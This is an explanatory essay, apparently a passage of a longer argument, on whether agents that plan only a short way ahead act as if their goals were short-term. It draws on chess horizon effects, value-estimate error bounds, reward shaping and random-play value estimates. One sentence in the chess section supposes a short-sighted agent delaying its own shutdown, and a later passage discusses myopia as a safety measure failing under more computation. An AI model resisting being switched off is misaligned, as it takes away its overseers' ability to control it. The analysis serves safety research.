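The calculation leaves out the effort of specifying what counts as an oak. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, points out that people can easily tell each other the goal of a task, with words or a picture of the result, but that specifying the same task to a robot takes substantial effort. Most earlier work with real robots relied on special sensors to provide the reward, such as thermal cameras for tracking fluids, or on tasks that the robot's own sensors could measure. A manager that receives only camera images would need some way to tell an oak from a beech and a living tree from a dead one.

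Defining a living oak on the estate may take a lot of bits, but a goal for day 30 needs that definition just as a goal for 100 years from now does. If the definition takes a million bits, the 30-day goal takes about 1,000,005 bits and the 100-year goal about 1,000,015. The 100-year goal may also need extra clauses, because more can happen in a century. For example, someone may redraw the estate's boundaries or plant hybrids that are only partly oak. Those clauses add to the description, but they don't multiply its length the way extra days multiply the number of possible plans.

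A second objection is that some goals are hard to check even when they can be stated briefly. Arbital's example of a cryptographic hash of the state of the universe is one. A milder example from chess is "Reach a position from which White can force a win", which is about as short as the definition of checkmate, but no practical method can check it for every position. Arbital also mentions goals that contradict themselves, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

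A goal can be short to state and still hard to check. The hash and the apples would be just as hopeless if they were due on Wednesday, so the date is not what makes those goals hard. Counting oaks is easy in any year for someone who is there. On Monday, though, the manager can only count the oaks in an estate it predicts, and the hard part is predicting the estate.

### Goals in trained networks

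A target date is easy to change if the agent stores it somewhere. Beren Millidge, in *Orthogonality is expensive*, argues that many trained systems are not built that way. His argument is only about whether one agent could switch between arbitrary goals while it runs, which he distinguishes from whether designers could build an agent for any goal.

An agent that can switch freely between goals has three separate parts: a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict the consequences of actions, and a reward function that ranks those consequences. A designer can change the goal by replacing only the reward function. But the agent has to plan afresh at every step, which takes a lot of computation. Developers therefore often train a network to produce actions or values directly, so that most of the computation happens once, during training. This makes the agent less flexible,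 since a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another. Millidge adds that a network trained only on a reward may learn only what matters for that reward, and then nobody can recover other information about the world from it.

Suppose developers train a manager to have as many saplings as possible alive after 30 days. It may become very good at fencing but may have learned nothing about what kills a forty-year-old oak. It also has no setting that anyone could change from 30 days to 100 years, so the developers would have to train it again to give it the longer goal. If the only reward came after a century, the manager might almost never get a useful signal, as the previous section explained.

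Commenters on the essay replied that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that every agent can take on a new goal. That reading is fair, but point (a) requires only that some agents hold their goals as criteria. Armstrong grants that neural networks and humans have no separate, replaceable goal component, but suggests that a designer could join a capable agent to a second component that rewards or punishes it according to whether a chosen goal is being met. The second component need not be very intelligent, because it only has to check. If the goal concerns oaks in 100 years, though, it could not make a final count until the century was over. Until then it would have to rely on a forecast, which is a value estimate and may be much harder to make than a count.

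So the objection holds for an agent whose goal exists only as a policy, and the 10-bit calculation doesn't apply to such an agent. How much this matters depends on what developers build. Millidge expects designs to fall somewhere between full flexibility and full specialisation, as he thinks humans do. One commenter suggested that foundation models, large models trained on very broad data, can pursue any goal that is plausible given that data, which covers most goals a person might have, including planting trees for one's grandchildren. Another thought that which goals a system can easily be given depends on its training. A system trained to chat would be easy to direct towards friendly conversation and hard to direct towards seeking power, and the reverse would be true of one trained to win long games.

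### When a stated goal is the agent's goal

Even a separately stored criterion may have no effect, like the sentence about oaks that an agent keeps in a file and never uses. One way to distinguish a goal an agent has from one that somebody has merely written down is to say that *an agent has a far-off goal only if its beliefs about far-off outcomes change what it does now*.

Suppose the manager learns that a reservoir will flood the lower half of the estate in year 80, and that this will have no effect before then, even on the price of land. If it starts planting on the upper half, a belief about year 80 has changed what it does now. If it believes the news and could easily plant higher up, but carries on as before, then the goal of having oaks in year 100 is not guiding that decision. The paperclip agent in Arbital meets this requirement, because any change in the number of paperclips it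 expects can change its choice of policy.

Jays bury acorns to eat in winter, and many of a wood's oaks may grow from the acorns they leave behind. These oaks are an effect of the jays' behavior and not a goal, because news that a reservoir will flood the wood in 80 years would not change where a jay buries its acorns.

It can be hard to tell how far off an agent's goal is just by watching it. An agent managing a woodland might mend the fence every morning because it wants saplings by spring or because it wants oaks in a century. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows a more general limit on inferring rewards from behaviour. For a wide class of assumptions about how agents act on their rewards, a reward inferred under one discount factor isn't guaranteed to be even mostly accurate under another, even if the two are almost equal. The same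 is true if the way the environment works changes slightly. So it helps to change only what the agent believes about the distant future and see whether it acts differently.

The criterion is necessary but not sufficient. The change has to make sense for the goal, so a manager that responded to the news by planting in the valley would hardly count as wanting oaks in year 100. Passing the test also doesn't prove that an agent wants the far-off goal for its own sake. If an owner pays the manager every evening according to a forecast of the oaks in year 100, the manager will also move its planting uphill, but perhaps only for the wages. An agent may also pass for some beliefs and fail for others, for example if it can take account of a flood but not of a slow change in the soil.

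People can now give a language-model agent (a language model that acts through software tools) a long-term goal in a single sentence, such as "Manage this estate so that as many oaks as possible are alive in 100 years." The model has learned roughly what an oak is from its training data, so the user doesn't have to repeat the work that Singh describes for robots for each new goal. Replacing "in 100 years" with "in 30 days" makes the sentence no easier to write or understand. This is good evidence for point (a), at least for goals people can describe in ordinary language.

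It is easy to instruct an agent to pursue a far-off goal, but the instruction is only weak evidence that the agent has the goal. The agent could write a convincing hundred-year plan and then choose the same daily actions it would have chosen with a 30-day target. One test would be to give two copies of the agent the same instruction, tell only one of them about the reservoir, and compare where they plant over many runs. Even a clear difference might last only as long as the instruction stays in the text that the model reads before each action, and the agent might be pursuing the oaks only because its training taught it to follow instructions.

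## When a short planning depth amounts to short-term goals

Premise 3 is that an agent that plans only a short way ahead acts as if it had only short-term goals. Whether this is true depends on how the agent treats anything beyond the depth it searches.

### An exact definition

An agent's cut-off goal is its original goal, except that anything more than h steps from now is worth nothing. The agent is effectively myopic over a set of situations if, because its planning is limited, it makes the same choice in each of them as an equally able agent with the cut-off goal. If two actions are tied under the cut-off goal, the agent must break the tie in a way that doesn't depend on outcomes beyond those h steps.

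The agent's behaviour has to be compared with that of an agent pursuing a cut-off version of the same goal, because almost any behaviour fits some short-term goal, such as planting acorns for its own sake.

The set of situations matters because an agent can be short-sighted in some and not in others. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) cites an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys chose between earlier and later rewards on a computer. In an abstract task, the monkeys acted as if a reward lost 10% of its value with each second of delay. In a task with similar timing that resembled foraging, the same monkeys discounted delayed rewards very little.

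The set must also include situations in which short-term and long-term goals favour different actions. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, describes two players who care only about the current round of a game. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both defect, they lose 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Defecting is never worse for either player and sometimes better, so both defect. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions. A lone defector and its partner then each expect half a point, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Someone who saw only this version might think the players were cooperating to protect a long-term relationship.

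### One point now or a hundred later

Suppose an agent can either take 1 point now or wait and get 100 points ten steps later, but not both. It scores each action by summing the rewards within its planning depth and a value estimate for the situation where its search ends. The table shows four such agents, and in each case the value estimate after taking the point is zero.

| Agent | Score for taking the point | Score for waiting | Choice |
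|---|---|---|---|
| Looks 2 steps ahead, counts the edge as zero | 1 | 0 | Takes the point |
| Looks 2 steps ahead, estimates 30 points to come | 1 | 30 | Waits |
| Looks 10 steps ahead, no discount | 1 | 100 | Waits |
| Looks 10 steps ahead, discount factor of 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | Takes the point |

The agent that estimates 30 points is badly wrong, but it still makes the right choice. Any estimate above 1 would lead it to wait, so its estimate could be too low by a factor of almost 100. An agent that thought waiting had only a 2% chance of leading to the 100 points would value waiting at 2 points and would still wait.

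Only differences between estimates affect the agent's choice. If it expected 30 points to come whichever action it chose, the scores would be 31 and 30, and it would take the point. So premise 3 holds for agents whose estimates take no account of what lies beyond the search, the simplest of which count everything there as zero. Premise 3 fails for an agent that has the same planning depth but even a rough idea of what comes later. Economists use agents with such rough ideas to model people. In Na and Xie's (2023) model of exchange rates, for example, people plan only a finite distance ahead but attach an approximate value to where they will be when the plan ends.

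### The horizon effect in chess

Early chess programs came close to ignoring everything beyond the end of their search. They aimed to win the game but could search only a few moves ahead, so they scored the final positions in the search by a fixed formula, mostly by counting pieces. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, coined the term "horizon effect" for the errors caused by combining such a formula with a search cut-off.

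In his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), Berliner describes a position in which Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* points out that any human player can see at once that White will lose it. Suppose White is a program that looks three half-moves ahead (White, Black, White) and then checks for captures. It first tries retreating the bishop, but a black pawn advances and the program finds that it will lose the bishop. It then tries pushing a pawn to threaten a knight. Black's best reply is to take the pawn, and White then retreats the bishop. The three half-moves are now over and Black has no capture that wins the bishop, so the program calculates that giving up a pawn has saved the bishop.

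On the program's next turn, the bishop is still in trouble, so it looks for something else to give up, such as a rook in exchange for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a position in which they were well ahead into a hopeless one.

He also describes the opposite error, in which a program takes an advantage too early. In one position, White can advance a pawn at once, and Black has to give up a knight to stop it from becoming a queen. That wins material within three half-moves. But White could first make two bishop moves that Black can't prevent, and then get the queen without letting Black give up the knight for the pawn. Like the agent that takes 1 point, the program takes the smaller gain because the larger one lies beyond its search.

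These programs were effectively myopic in positions where the formula didn't reflect the coming trouble. For example, it counted a trapped bishop as a whole bishop. But they weren't myopic in every position, because the formula also added points for features like a centrally placed king or control of an open file, which matter mostly because of what they lead to later.

The bishop example also suggests that a short-sighted agent may not be passive. The program gave up a pawn and then a rook to push a loss beyond its planning depth. A manager that can plan only as far as Wednesday might likewise sell timber cheaply on Monday to put off a bill until Thursday, and it might delay being switched off in the same way.

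### Unable to see far, or indifferent

In the table, the agent that counts the edge as zero and the agent that discounts heavily both take the point. Two people on an online forum argued about whether these agents really differ. One imagined a Go player with a million processor cycles a second, which can't search 150 moves ahead however much it cares about the position at move 150. It has to limit its search, so it ignores rewards far in the future, which this person considered a kind of discounting. The other replied that how much an agent cares about the future comes before any question of how it should act, and that an agent short of computation can switch to a less accurate method that needs less computation instead of ending the calculation early.

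Planning only a short way ahead is different from having short-term goals, but some players that plan this way behave as if their goals were short-term. A Go player that searches ten moves ahead and then counts captured stones will grab stones as if it only wanted to have them by the tenth move. A player that searches just as far but then judges roughly who controls each part of the board will give up a few stones for a better position.

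Gabaix and Laibson model an agent that gives future rewards their full weight but can forecast them only roughly. They prove that an observer who assumed the agent's choices reflected its preferences would wrongly conclude that it discounts future rewards. An observer has to change something about the agent or its situation to find out whether it can't predict far ahead or doesn't care about what happens later.

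One way to distinguish a short planning depth from short-term goals is to tell the agent about a distant consequence, such as the reservoir that will flood the estate in year 80. If somebody tells both agents that waiting leads to 100 points, the one with limited search can use 100 as its value estimate and wait. The one with a discount factor of 0.5 already knew this and still takes the point. But this test works only if the agent can use the information. Berliner's programs had no way to take in a warning such as "You are going to lose that bishop", so failing to react to it would not have shown that they didn't care about the loss.

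Goda, Manchester and Sojourner ran a similar experiment with people in *Do Income Projections Affect Retirement Saving?* (2013). They divided nearly 17,000 University of Minnesota employees into four groups. One got nothing, and the other three got brochures about saving for retirement. The fullest brochure showed how much extra retirement income people of the reader's age could expect if they saved more. In the next six months, 5.3% of those who got this brochure changed their contributions, compared with 4.1% of those who got nothing. On average, the group with the fullest brochure raised its saving by $85 a year more than the group without one. The same researchers report in *What will my account really be worth?* (2014) that this was 3.6% of the average contribution.

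The effect was smaller among people who said they preferred to live "pretty much for today", as one would expect if they cared less about old age. It was also smaller among people who had trouble paying their bills, who may care a great deal about old age but have no money to spare. However, the fullest brochure did not have a significantly larger effect than one with only general advice, so the income figures may have contributed little. Most people changed nothing, and we can't tell why from the experiment.

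Another test is to offer the agent a known gain later in return for a small loss now. The estate's owner could offer a contract under which the manager gives up a load of timber today and a neighbour plants 500 oaks on the estate in year 90. A manager that wants oaks in year 100 should accept even if it can plan only three days ahead, because the later gain is written into the contract, while a manager whose goal ends on Wednesday should refuse.

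The offer must not include anything the agent wants now. *Non-myopia stories*, another forum post, describes a stamp collector with strictly short-term goals that acts as if it had long-term ones because somebody gives it stamps today for doing so.

People who save for a pension accept this kind of loss every month, mostly without working out forty years of budgets. In a survey about preparing for retirement, Binswanger and Carman (2012, *How real people make long-term decisions*) found that people who used a simple rule of thumb behaved like those who made proper plans, while people with no system saved substantially less. The rule may not cause all of the difference, because people who care more about retirement may be more likely to adopt one. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with premise 3, since a person who follows a rule such as "save a tenth of every pay cheque" needs hardly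 any lookahead and still provides for old age.

People can also fail these tests for reasons other than poor foresight or indifference. According to *The Role of Behavioral Economics and Behavioral Decision Making*, a review of research on Americans' retirement savings, people would save suboptimally even with complete and accurate information, for reasons that include procrastination and poor self-control.

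### What more computation changes

The third test is to give the agent more computation and see whether its choices change. With two actions per step, searching ten steps ahead instead of two takes about 256 times as much computation. With that much computation, the agent that counted the edge as zero will find the 100 points and wait for them, but the agent with a discount factor of 0.5 will take the 1 point however much computation it has.

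Sometimes an agent needs to plan only one step further to get a much larger reward. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a paper on agents built from language models, gives a proof with two actions. One has the higher immediate score but leads nowhere, and the other leads to a reward M on the next step. An agent that goes by immediate scores always picks the dead end. Keeping several promising sequences instead of one doesn't help if the agent ranks them only by their scores so far. An agent that looks one step further gets M, which can be arbitrarily large.

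In a maze, an observer can run the test in reverse by making the search harder. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) describes an agent that can go to an orange star or a blue one, and goes to the blue one when the orange one is harder to find. A limited search explains its routes, which no single set of preferences could produce under perfect planning. The paper's method estimates from the agent's behaviour how much computation it uses, and an observer can use that estimate to decide how to help. A hint to move right at the start might be enough to get the agent to the orange star.

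People's planning depth can change too. *Approximate planning in spatial search* reviews studies in which people appear to search only to a limited depth. In games such as chess and Four in a Row, more expert players search deeper. Gabaix and Laibson describe an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people divided a tedious task between now and later. Those who had an hour to think before choosing made more patient choices.

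This matters for safety because effective myopia lasts only as long as computation is scarce. In one of Berliner's examples, a former world champion playing 20 games at once found a checkmate that begins with a queen sacrifice and takes 19 half-moves. The best programs of 1974 searched about five half-moves ahead, so they would have evaluated the sacrifice as the loss of a queen. A chess engine today would find the checkmate quickly. It has the same goal as the 1974 programs, to win the game, but it acts on consequences that were too far ahead for them to calculate.

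The same could happen with an agent whose safety depended on its short planning depth. Its owner might move it to a faster computer, or let it run longer on each decision, without changing its goal. Tests on the slower computer would be weak evidence of how it would behave on the faster one. If the agent instead had a goal that ended on Wednesday, extra computation would make it better at getting what it wants by then, which could also be dangerous, but would not give it a reason to care about what happens afterward.

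An agent that can choose how long to search may be least short-sighted when the stakes are highest. *Complexity and Bounded Rationality in Individual Decision Problems* (Diasakos, 2009) models an agent for which looking further ahead takes effort. Its choices get closer to those of a fully rational agent as the benefits of deeper search grow relative to that effort. Such an agent might look short-sighted in routine decisions but plan much further ahead when a decision is important.

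Another difference appears if agents can rewrite themselves. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study how much such agents can lose, measured by their original standards. If an agent's only fault is that it uses the wrong discount factor, being able to rewrite itself doesn't increase the worst possible loss. If it sometimes picks an action slightly worse than the best one, as an agent with a limited search will, the worst possible loss grows exponentially over time. With a discount factor of 0.9, an initial error of at most 0.01 and each step worth at most 1, the agent could by step 67 be losing everything it might still have gained. This can happen because the agent discounts later damage, so it may accept a change to itself that is ruinous in the long run. These are worst cases rather than forecasts, but they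 are a reason to distinguish between the two kinds of short-sightedness.

More computation doesn't remove effective myopia when the cause is chaos or a poor model, and deeper search can move the problem further ahead without solving it. Some chess programs checked their preferred line two half-moves further. This exposed threats that took one move to carry out, but not those that took two or more. Berliner concluded that merely shifting the horizon was not an adequate cure.

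### When long-run estimates are mostly noise

A defender of premise 3 could accept all this and still argue that real agents know so little about the far future that their estimates of it are mostly noise. A sensible agent would give such estimates almost no weight, so in practice it would be as myopic as one that counted the edge as zero.

Gabaix and Laibson's model makes this argument precise. Their agent makes an unbiased but noisy forecast of a future reward and combines it with what it knows about the average reward of that kind. If that average is zero, the agent should multiply its forecast by

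D = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance),

where the noise variance measures how widely forecasts scatter around the truth, and the prior variance how much rewards of that kind differ from one another. If the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay t, this becomes D = 1/(1 + αt), where α is the ratio of the two variances for a delay of one step. The agent acts as if it discounted the future, although it doesn't.

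A driver who sees a pothole far ahead illustrates the model. Steering around it would lower the driver's utility by 2 and hitting it would lower it by 4, but hitting most potholes lowers it by only about 1. The noise variance is nine times the prior variance, so D is 0.1, and on average the driver expects hitting the pothole to lower utility by 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. Because this is less than 2, the driver goes straight into the pothole, despite caring about the damage, because they can't estimate it accurately enough.

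With α at 0.1, an illustrative figure from Gabaix and Laibson, D is one half after ten steps. On average the agent would then value the 100 points at 50 and still wait. The average estimate would fall below 1 only if the 100 points were more than 990 steps away. As the delay grows without limit, the agent becomes certain to take any immediate gain. So the objection is right when the noise is large compared with the real differences between outcomes and the agent has something to gain now.

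Both conditions can fail. The manager may have no idea which of two kinds of acorn will do better over a century, but it can be fairly sure that cutting down every oak will leave fewer oaks. The noise may also shrink, though noise that comes from chaos would remain. Gabaix and Laibson argue that agents forecast better, and so act more patiently, when they have more experience, better information or more time to think.

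The objection is weakest when two actions are equally good in the short run. Multiplying both estimates by the same small D doesn't change which is larger, so the agent can still choose between the actions even when D makes both estimates tiny. Suppose the manager chooses each day between two jobs that take equally long and cost the same, and its estimates lead it to the better job for the oaks only 55% of the time. If its errors on different days are independent, it has about a 99.9% chance of picking the better job on most of the first 1,000 days. If its estimates were wrong in the same direction every day, the errors would not average out, and the manager would work steadily towards the wrong thing.

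## Value estimates that stand in for the far future

An agent that looks two steps ahead can still wait for a reward ten steps away if it has a rough estimate of the value that lies beyond its search. How well this works over a century depends on how accurate the agent's estimates are and where it gets them.

### One step is enough with exact values

Write V*(s) for the most reward an agent can expect from situation s onwards if it always acts as well as possible, counting later rewards with a discount factor γ. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, links the value of a situation to the values of the situations that can come next:

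V*(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × the average of V*(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s, and s′ is the next situation. The value of a situation is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the next situation, averaged over the situations that could follow.

An agent that knows V* exactly never needs to look more than one step ahead. For each action it adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next situation, and it takes the action with the highest sum. This is called acting greedily on the values. The value of tomorrow's situation already includes every reward after tomorrow, so a deeper search would only add up the same rewards again. (This requires a discount factor below 1 or a fixed end date. With neither, an agent could put off a reward for ever, because the reward would be worth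 just as much tomorrow.)

The manager of the 1,000-state estate solved this equation for every state on every day when it worked backwards from the last day of the century. With the resulting table of values, it needs only two lookups each morning to choose the action that is better for the oaks in year 100. Its planning depth is then one day, and its goal horizon is 100 years.

### How small errors add up

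Real estimates are not exact. Suppose the agent's estimate for every situation is off by at most e. At worst, the estimate after the best action is too low by e and the estimate after some other action is too high by e, so the agent may choose an action that is worse than the best one by up to 2γe. If this happens at every step, the discounted losses add up to at most

2γe / (1 − γ).

In *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020) credit this bound to Singh and Yee. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends it to agents whose objective accounts for risk as well as the average result.

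Looking further ahead helps because the agent uses its value estimates only at the end of the search, where discounting has shrunk their errors. If the agent has an exact model and searches all possibilities h steps ahead before each action, it can lose at most 2γ^h e / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and e is the largest error in the estimates. The table gives this limit for e = 0.01 and rewards of at most 1 per step.

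| Discount factor | Highest possible total | Loss limit, 1 step ahead | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.000005 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.98 | 1.81 | 0.73 |
| 0.99998 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 998 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the value estimates can cause a loss of up to 1.98, which is 198 times as large. That loss is only about 2% of the highest possible total, but keeping it that small requires estimates accurate to one part in 10,000 of the total. A discount factor of 0.99998 leaves a reward about half its weight after 100 years, and the same 2% guarantee then requires accuracy to one part in five million. If the estimates are off by 1% of the highest possible total, which would be a small error for a forecast 100 years ahead, the limit on the loss is larger than the total itself and guarantees nothing.

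Lookahead helps less when the goal is far away, because giving weight to a distant goal requires a discount factor close to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, searching about seven more steps ahead halves the possible loss. With 0.99 it takes 69 more steps, and with 0.99998 it takes about 34,700, or 95 years at one step per day.

The oak goal has no discount but has an end date, so if the manager's value estimates are off by up to e oaks, it can lose up to 2e oaks per day for 36,500 days. With an error of a hundredth of an oak, it could lose up to 730 oaks in total.

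All these figures are worst cases, in which errors mislead the agent every day. An error makes no difference when one action is clearly better. With e = 0.01, the agent always picks the best action if the next best is worse by more than 0.02. The bounds therefore show that small errors, which matter little over a month, can be disastrous over a century if they keep biasing the agent's choices in the same direction, not that a manager with rough estimates will do badly.

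Sikchi and colleagues apply their analysis to a planner that counts all reward beyond its search as zero. The error e then equals the largest true value, which can be 100 with a discount factor of 0.99, so almost any sensible guess is better than zero in the worst case.

They also prove a bound that allows for errors in the agent's model. Deeper search makes the agent rely less on its value estimates and more on its model, so it helps when the estimates are less accurate than the model. Bejjani, Papallas and colleagues (2018), in *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter*, found that looking ahead helped a robot push an object to a target without disturbing the things around it. Existing planners took between tens of seconds and minutes to produce a plan, too slow for replanning after every push. The researchers trained a neural network on solved examples to estimate how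 far each situation was from the goal. The robot succeeded much less often when it acted greedily on these estimates than when it first looked a few steps ahead.

The guarantee is even weaker when an agent has to learn its estimates from its own behaviour, alternately improving its policy and its estimates. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) quotes a bound for this case that multiplies the error by 2γ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the limit rises from 1.98 to 198, which is more than the agent could earn.

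### Bringing distant value into today's reward

A designer who has a value estimate can also build it into the reward. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policy is best. In this method, called potential-based reward shaping, the designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward after each step.

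Suppose the manager gets its only reward on the last day of the century, and the owner sets the potential at 0.2 for each living sapling. There is no discount, so γ is 1 and the daily bonus is just the change in potential. If the manager plants ten saplings it gets 2 at once, and if deer eat three of them it loses 0.6. Over T days the bonuses add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀.

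When the bonuses are added up, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the owner sets the final potential to zero, the bonuses always total −Φ₀, which depends only on how the estate started. Every policy's score shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. The intermediate potentials also cancel with a discount, leaving a total of γ^TΦ_T − Φ₀.

A simpler bonus of 0.2 for every sapling planted could change the best policy, because the manager could plant a sapling, dig it up and plant it again for another 0.2. With a potential, the manager loses the 0.2 when it digs the sapling up. Even a badly chosen potential leaves the best policy unchanged, although it may make that policy harder to learn.

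If the potential equals V*, the shaped reward averages zero for the best action and less than zero for any worse one. An agent that maximized only today's shaped reward would therefore follow the best hundred-year policy, as a forest manager might if paid every evening according to a forecast of the oaks' eventual value.

Shaping on its own doesn't make an agent look less far ahead. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, note that a learning algorithm with a shaped reward still tries to work out the long-run consequences of its actions, because its discount factor is the same as before. Their method changes both. It takes a guess h(s) at the value of each situation, called a heuristic, and a mixing number λ between 0 and 1, and gives the agent a new task with

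- reward r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γ × the average of h(s′), and
- discount factor λγ.

Setting λ = 1 gives the original task, while with λ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and the heuristic has to account for everything later. For values in between, the agent works out the near future and relies on the heuristic for more of the rest as λ gets smaller. If γ is 0.99, the horizon falls from about 100 steps to about 17 with λ = 0.95, and to about 2 with λ = 0.5. The agent starts with a low λ and raises it as it gains experience, so it solves a series of tasks with gradually longer horizons and ends up working on the original one.

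Cheng and colleagues show that a policy that earns less can provide a better heuristic. Their example is a row of ten positions in which the best policy is always to move right. An agent with half the usual discount factor and no heuristic behaves short-sightedly. If it uses the values of that short-sighted policy as its heuristic, with λ = 0.5, it still misses the best policy. If it uses the values of a policy that moves at random, it finds the best one, even though the random policy earns even less from the starting position than the short-sighted one. The random policy's values are more useful because they rise and fall along the row in the same way as the true values.

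They also prove a result under a more general condition. A heuristic is "improvable" if its value for every situation is no higher than what the agent gets by taking the best single step and then using the heuristic for the next situation. The true values of any policy, however bad, meet this condition. With such a heuristic, the agent's loss depends only on how much the heuristic underestimates the situations that the best policy passes through. So a designer should prefer estimates that are too low where data are scarce, and needs data that cover the path a very good agent would take. For the estate, data from woods where oaks did well would be much more useful than records of failed plantings.

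In tests on simulated robots, the method generally sped up learning, though the gain was small for one robot and another may have settled on a worse solution. Shortening the horizon with a heuristic of zero brought no further gain, so the speed-up came from the heuristic's estimates, not just from the shorter horizon. For most of the robots, the researchers built the heuristic from attempts by the same learning algorithm in earlier training runs.

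### Judging situations by random play

Surprisingly, the values of a random policy can be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues examined how often they are in their 155 benchmark tasks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the computer-generated games in Procgen, and 33 small grid worlds. They listed every state of every task, in some cases tens of millions, to calculate exact values.

"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" considers an agent that judges each action by the average score it would get by taking that action and then playing at random until the end. Always taking the action with the highest such score is the best possible policy in 104 of the paper's 155 tasks, about two-thirds. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, solved 95 of the 155.

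| | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Acting greedily on random play's values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Acting greedily on random play's values is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the tasks in the first row and 29% of those in the second. In the 15 tasks where PPO succeeded but the values from random play weren't enough on their own, adding a few steps of lookahead was enough.

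Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy. It starts with the first action of the task and works like this:

1. Try every possible sequence of k actions, and after each one play at random to the end. Do this m times per sequence.
2. Average the scores for each sequence, and keep the first action of the best one.
3. Go back to the start, replay the actions kept so far, and choose the next action in the same way.

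With A possible actions and T steps, this takes T² × A^k × m steps of experience. The effective horizon is k + log_A m for the best choice of k and m. It combines how far the algorithm has to search with how many random runs it needs to tell good actions from bad ones. If one day of search and 100 random runs per action were enough on a 100-day estate with two possible actions each day, the effective horizon would be about 7.6. The manager would need two million steps of experience, compared with 6 × 10^31 in the worst case.

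The effective horizon can be short even when the reward is far away. If every correct action earns a point but the agent receives all the points at the end, the effective horizon is short, because random play to the end scores slightly higher after a correct first action. If only one exact sequence of actions earns anything, as with a combination lock, the effective horizon is about as long as the task. Random play almost never hits the right sequence, so the agent needs an enormous number of runs to see any difference between its first actions. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2.

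Across the tasks that PPO solved, predictions from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed. The correlation was 0.69 for the planning window, which ignores rewards beyond a fixed number of steps, and 0.24 for the worst-case formula. In 86% of tasks, the effective horizon also correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed.

Because these tasks were deterministic, an agent could return to exactly the same situation and try something else. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added chance to the same 155 tasks by giving each step a 25% probability of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, choosing the action with the highest value under random play still achieved at least 95% of the best possible score, and a few steps of lookahead were enough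 in many others. The paper's new algorithm, SQIRL, trains a neural network to predict the results of random play, because the agent may never see the same situation twice. SQIRL solved 69 tasks, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN, another common algorithm, and only 26 for Greedy Over Random Policy. It never solved a task that both PPO and DQN failed.

There are several reasons to think this result would be weaker outside games. The tasks lasted between 10 and 200 steps, and the researchers cut some of them short to keep the number of states manageable. An agent could play each one thousands of times and got immediate feedback from the score. Game designers also tend to let beginners score something by pressing buttons almost at random, so that they keep playing. Both studies included full-length Atari games, where the simple algorithms often did about as well as PPO and DQN. The short tasks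 are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although all the tasks were games.

Value estimates from random play could be useless on the estate. Suppose that each day the manager can either fell an oak or leave it standing. If it chooses at random, an estate with 500 oaks will be bare in about three years, so random play will almost always end with no oaks in year 100, whatever the manager does today. The manager would have to plan about 97 years ahead for the random play after that to leave any trees. Estimates from random play work best where most mistakes do limited damage. A manager that needs to avoid irreversible mistakes for a century needs estimates based on more competent behaviour.

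### Chess without search

Chess programs have traditionally relied on search to make up for rough value estimates. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far a trained estimate could replace search. They took ten million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To choose a move, the program uses the network to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate. It has no procedure for looking at later positions.

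In fast games against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, many of which require a sequence of correct moves, and fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was 2299. The researchers suggest that ratings from games against humans and against programs may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

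Search still made a large difference. In a tournament among programs, the network was rated 2299 and the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data was rated 2711. With that gap, the weaker program would score about one point in twelve games on average. AlphaZero was rated 1992 when it used only its value network and 2470 when it used search. Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source program, was rated 2418 without search and 2858 with it.

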